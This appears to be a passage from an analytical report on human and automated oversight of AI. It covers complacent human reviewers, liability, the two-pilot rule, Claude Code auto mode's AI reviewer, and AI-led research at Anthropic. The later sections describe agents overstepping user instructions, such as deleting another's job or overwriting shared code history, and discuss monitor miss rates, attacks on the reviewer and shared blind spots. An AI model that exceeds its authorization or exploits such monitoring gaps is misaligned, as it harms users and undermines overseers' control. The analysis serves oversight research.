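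The experiments on people and AI support Green's doubts about untested oversight, but they don't show that oversight always fails. Raters at Google DeepMind improved on an AI fact-checker when they handled its least certain cases. A testing requirement suits this mixed evidence because an agency with a design that works could show it. The agency would have to repeat the test after launch, since caseworkers in a trial haven't yet seen thousands of correct recommendations or gone a year without deciding a case on their own. It should also test its existing procedure, because unaided officials make mistakes too.

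Defenders of human review can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses their benefits may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can understand them and change the decision. Without that chance, they may feel that they weren't treated as a person, even if the decision is correct. They also need someone who must answer for the result. EU data protection law already lets people subject to certain fully automated decisions ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

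This is a good argument for appeals, because the claimant brings new information and a reason to look closely, so the reviewer doesn't have to stay alert through thousands of correct cases. It gives little support to having an official approve every decision at the start, since an official who doesn't read the file provides neither a hearing nor real accountability. But appeals come too late when the harm is immediate, as with a wrong drug dose.

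### Who takes the blame?

The "moral crumple zone" mentioned in the first section is Elish's idea. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person who takes the blame for an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to take over if necessary, was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving, and had reduced the crew of its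 test cars from two people to one.

The safety board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticized Uber for doing too little about complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver was partly to blame, since the job was to watch the road and the brake pedal worked. But Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly, then removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse. If the law punishes only the person at the wheel, the company has little reason to design the next job better. Article 26 partly avoids this by requiring the deployer to provide competent, supported overseers.

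### Making capable people worth paying for

Liability could change what companies gain from careful review while leaving them to choose how to do it. If the payments company had to compensate customers for every wrong payment, it would bear the whole loss, and the clerk's 50-cent check would save it 90 cents in losses. But customers have to notice the loss, prove whose fault it was and find it worth claiming. If they recovered only half of what they lost, and the company bore no other part of the loss, its share would be 50%, below the 56% at which the check pays for itself.

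Bauer studies how promises of compensation can help clients recognize firms with capable staff. When AI makes everyone's work look good, clients can't judge a firm by its work. Bauer cites a study of an online labour market in which, after language models arrived, written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete a job successfully. A promise to pay for failures is still informative because it costs a firm more if its staff miss more failures.

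Suppose two engineering firms use the same AI for load calculations. It fails in one case in 100, and a failure that nobody catches costs the client $5,000. Clients can prove half of these failures. Each firm considers promising $10,000 for every proven failure, which would let it charge $25 more per case:

| | Capable staff | Weak staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI failures they catch | 80% | 20% |
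| Expected compensation per case | $10 | $40 |
| Result of making the promise | $15 gain | $15 loss |

If the promised amount is between $6,250 and $25,000, only the capable firm gains from making the promise, so clients can trust a firm that makes it. Below that range the weak firm would gain too, and above it neither firm would.

The law can block this in several ways. Here the firm has to promise twice the actual loss to make up for failures that clients can't prove. Courts in some countries treat such sums as penalties and refuse to enforce them. If a court allowed only the $5,000 loss, the weak firm's expected cost would fall to $20 and it would make the promise too. In the calibration, Bauer assumes that US courts enforce no more than the actual loss, English courts about three times as much, and German courts almost any sum that businesses negotiate individually. Among ten combinations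 of five occupations with British or American law, only software development and auditing under British law allow a large enough promise.

Clients also learn nothing from a provider's promise of compensation if somebody else pays it. England's National Health Service pools the cost of clinical negligence, and in Bauer's account a provider's contribution doesn't depend on how capable its staff are. Where the law limits how much providers can promise, Bauer suggests making failures easier to prove, for example with better logs and audit trails. If clients could prove every failure, compensation equal to the loss would be enough to cover them.

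The argument relies on the strong assumptions that firms have unlimited liability for their faults by default, that contracts can only reduce this liability, and that every failure costs the client the same known amount. Bauer calls the last of these the sharpest untested assumption in the model. The figures for each country illustrate legal differences and don't estimate the laws' effects. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has published a practitioners' book that draws on this work.

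Even if the promises reveal which firms are capable, the extra revenue may not cover the cost of keeping staff skilled. When the AI improves to one failure in 1,000, clients have a tenth as much at stake. If the extra charge shrinks in proportion, to $2.50, the capable firm gains $1.50 per case instead of $15. But according to the fallback-skill formula, its staff now need to work more cases themselves to stay capable. Bauer therefore treats producing skill as a separate investment problem that liability law doesn't solve.

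### Why airliners still have two pilots

Regulation has kept a costly human check in aviation. EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having both at the controls. It concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

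According to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a replacement for the second pilot would have to notice that the remaining pilot was unwell about as fast as a colleague, who took 90 seconds on average in one simulation study. Existing sensors are less accurate than a colleague, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask about it. The replacement would also have to cross-check decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned. Waking the resting pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

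EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot during cruise, even though the research hadn't proved that flying with one is dangerous. The sleep experiment had few participants and found no effect of grogginess on crew performance, and manufacturers hadn't supplied details of their planned systems. EASA first requires data from normal two-pilot flights showing that new cockpit technology improves safety. Offices usually do the opposite, keeping a reviewer only if somebody can show that the reviewer is worth the salary.

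Commercial pressure to fly with fewer pilots continues. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement by a federation of transport unions, says that some airlines support the manufacturers' proposals, which it calls cost-cutting, though the unions have jobs to protect. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, so the savings that EASA has turned down so far may be small. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had originally planned to decide in 2027. EASA is meanwhile preparing for more advanced automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the agency's description of future operations in which the human user may be remote or "not present".

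Exceptions need enforcement too. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew an authorization to fly certain Cessna Citation jets with one pilot, citing "widespread noncompliance" with its rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

The comparison with offices is limited because training and procedures give a second pilot real work to do. An inspector can count names on an invoice as easily as pilots, but a second name is much weaker evidence that a second person did any real work.

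### What could an inspector measure?

A legal duty for offices would therefore have to test what reviewers achieve. The most direct measure is the share of planted errors they catch. If the law requires 70%, a company that catches 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, and the inspector can be fairly confident that it complies. The inspector should choose the errors, since a company could plant obvious ones.

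Time per case is easier to record but also easier to fake, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. It works best as a warning sign, because if the typical approval takes less time than it takes to open the original invoice, most approvals involved no real check.

The rate of overrides means little unless somebody establishes which ones were justified. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewers at two companies each override it 40 times:

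| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 35 | 5 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 5 | 35 |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | 80 |

Both companies have an override rate of 4%, but company B would do better without its reviewers. An independent expert would have to re-examine a sample of cases, including some that the reviewers approved, to find this out. As the AI improves, a small sample will contain few genuine errors, so the expert will have to rely more on planted ones.

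For judgement calls like those in the farming trial, where there is no error to detect, a law could instead require people to record their own view before they see the AI's.

EU rules already set a detection standard for many airport security officers. A similar standard for clerks who check AI output should hold the employer responsible for the result. Otherwise a company could respond to a low score by dismissing the clerk and giving the next one just as little time. The AI Act leaves room for such a standard, because the European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could specify what counts as effective oversight.

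## What becomes of oversight when people no longer do the work?

A detection standard for clerks is useful only while clerks still look at individual payments. As a company hands more of the work to an agent, its people usually move further from each action. They go from approving payments one at a time to reviewing plans and samples, and later they may only write the rules while a second AI checks the first. If the agent makes 4,000 payments a month, the office would look roughly like this at each stage:

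| What people do | What they see | What they can correct | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each payment | Every payment the agent proposes | Any payment before it goes out | That the agent overlooked no invoice and read each one correctly |
| Review the plan and a sample | The intended method and 50 finished payments | The method in advance, and mistakes in the sample afterwards | The other 3,950 payments, and that the agent kept to its plan |
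| Write rules while another AI checks | The rules, the blocked payments and the monthly totals | The rules for future payments | That the checker understands the rules and notices when the agent breaks them |

Checking a random sample is a good way to find recurring faults. If the agent misreads every invoice in a certain format, and a tenth of invoices use it, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include one. But if the agent makes eight unrelated mistakes in the month, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them, and the money will already have been paid by the time someone checks.

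Writing rules is part of what Passi and Singh call steering. They distinguish configuration, which limits what an agent can do, from guidance, which tells it how to work within those limits. A $5,000 cap that the payment system enforces is configuration, and it holds regardless of the agent's judgment. An instruction to query "unusual" invoices is guidance, and how well it works depends on how well the agent judges what is unusual.

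Improving a rule can do more than rejecting one payment, because the rule applies to every later payment. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee what could go wrong. For example, a rule about changed bank details won't stop a payment to a supplier that never existed.

Some programmers already review an agent's results without watching most of its work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes one who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning the programmer found three proposed code changes. The programmer could read the changes, but nobody had watched the seven hours of actions that produced them.

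### An AI that reviews another AI's actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without review, since the user can inspect and undo the edits. A second AI model judges riskier actions before they happen.

The reviewer considers what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In an example adapted from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer is meant to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

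The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse. Delegation between agents needs a separate check because the second agent's instructions look as if they came from the user. The reviewer therefore examines the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

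After repeated blocks, the system returns control to the user. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the system ends the run.

The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its shared history.

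#### What the flagged sessions can show

In the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that let Anthropic use their data. An AI model scored harm from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a score of 7 or more, for harm such as deleting records from a live database.

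Auto mode was optional at the time, so the comparison wasn't randomized, and riskier work under manual approval could explain part of the gap. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the result depends on how many harmless sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 10 were seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If they flagged 160 manual sessions in total but 420 automatic ones, perhaps because automatic sessions run longer and contain more odd-looking actions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. A fairer test would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm in all their sessions.

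Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, which is consistent with its view that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Missing the deletion of a customer database could ruin a business, which is far worse than losing an hour's work to an error in a draft. High-stakes changes are also rarer than routine commands, so people are more likely to stay attentive when reviewing them.

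### Is the new arrangement better oversight?

The simplest argument for automatic review is that machines don't tire. In Anthropic's tester experiment, people caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, while the automatic reviewer's catch rate stayed the same.

Engineers can also repair an automated reviewer in a way that a company can't fix a clerk's inattention. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, attacked the reviewer for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught.

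The third advantage is that people can spend the time they save on questions that need their judgement, such as whether the agent's plan makes sense. But their employer may give them more agents to supervise instead.

The main argument against replacing a human reviewer with a model is that the agent and its reviewer may have the same blind spots. In auto mode, both are Claude models. Backslash Security, a software security company, considers the reviewer almost certainly better than the human it replaces, but asks whether one model can guard another.

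A good test score could hide the problem. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions. Seventy are slips, and the reviewer catches 95% of them. The other 30 come from a false belief that the reviewer shares, such as that a certain database is only a test copy, and it catches 10% of those. The reviewer misses about 30 harmful actions in total, 27 of which come from the shared belief. If engineers tested it only on slips, it would score 95%, although it catches only about 70% of all the harmful actions.

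Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model prevents persuasion, but it doesn't remove false beliefs that both models acquired in training. A reviewer from another company might have different false beliefs. Anthropic's published tests don't measure how much the models' blind spots overlap, so the size of this risk is unknown. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since the testers tended to miss the same commands as the machine.

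Somebody also has to be able to judge the reviewer. Anthropic could calculate the 17% miss rate because people had still been watching. The 52 cases behind that figure came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or a later check flagged it. Anthropic's staff now use auto mode by default, so they have fewer chances to refuse actions, and the supply of such cases may shrink as the company relies more on the reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

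A company could keep a random share of sessions under careful human approval and plant errors in others. Both measures need people who can recognize a harmful action, and such people will be harder to find if nobody practises the work. Outsiders can also help. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

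Auto mode is probably an improvement for the many users who were approving prompts without reading them or had switched the prompts off. The published evidence doesn't show that it is an improvement for people who were checking carefully.

### Who steers the development of AI?

AI companies have taken this shift furthest in their own research, where people hand over work that includes building the next models. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to 杨's Chinese report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, "leads" means that Claude does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.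 These figures are Anthropic's own estimates and rely on ratings by its own models.

About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once. They made over a billion decisions in August, and monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000, as 杨 also reports. At five minutes each, 11 full-time employees could examine the roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, but spending ten seconds on every decision would take more than 17,000 employees. People at Anthropic can therefore study what the software blocks, but they have to trust it about almost everything it allows.

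The low rate of blocks doesn't count harmful decisions that the software missed, so it isn't an error rate. The number missed is hard to estimate by sampling. If one decision in 100,000 were seriously harmful, there would be 10,000 such decisions a month. But to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower than that, a reviewer would have to examine about 300,000 decisions at random and find none seriously harmful.

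According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted research work that people still supervised.

The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would continue to oversee the process (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). People still set the direction at both companies, but neither company's figures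 show how well those people could detect a mistake in the work they no longer do.

### When institutions no longer need people's work

A clerk who pays invoices by hand is also a check on the company. A manager who wants to pay a supplier that doesn't exist needs someone's cooperation, and the clerk can refuse or tell an auditor. If an obedient AI agent pays the invoices instead, the manager can go ahead without anyone's help, and the company loses a safeguard that nobody designed and that isn't on any list of controls.

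*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which creates an incentive to keep people willing and able to contribute.

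In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because they work. States have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make governments more responsive, and add that the need for educated workers encouraged public schooling.

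If AI replaces human work, these incentives weaken. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little financial reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. Each system also affects the others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend money to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. All this can happen without any AI rebelling or seeking power. People could even become richer while losing influence, though in the worst case they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

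By this argument, better oversight of each agent may not be enough, because an agent that does exactly what its company wants can still help the company act against everyone else's interests. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI more control. They argue that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

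#### How strong is the argument?

The historical premise is open to challenge. Slaveholding societies depended heavily on enslaved people's work and denied them almost every right. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. People may also have other sources of power. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote.

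Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies dependent on human work have done terrible things. They can also answer that pensioners live in countries that still need other people's work, so the treatment of pensioners doesn't show how a government would treat its citizens if it needed nobody's work. But no such country has existed, so there is no direct evidence for the prediction either. The argument gives good reason to think that people would lose one source of power, but weaker reason to think that votes, property and law would fail too.

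Another objection, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, is that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could reduce the demand that pays for AI, or lead voters to restrict it. Such a reaction is less likely if people grow richer as they lose influence, since there may be no crisis to provoke it.

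People might also notice and act in time. Europe's two-pilot rule shows that a regulator can keep people in a job despite commercial pressure. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this pressure also acts on politics and public opinion. Their argument is stronger for an economy full of AI companies than for one industry trying to save on pilots.

The dispute also depends on how quickly institutions change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They also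 urge institutional reform.

Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that an organization can change very fast, but Anthropic builds the technology and employs many people who understand it. A court or a tax office has older systems, legal duties and staff who would need training. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, most institutions have time to decide which decisions people should keep making and to preserve the skills those decisions require. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right too, because their argument is about gradual change, and an institution can give up its human checks one at a time over 20 years, with a sensible reason for each.
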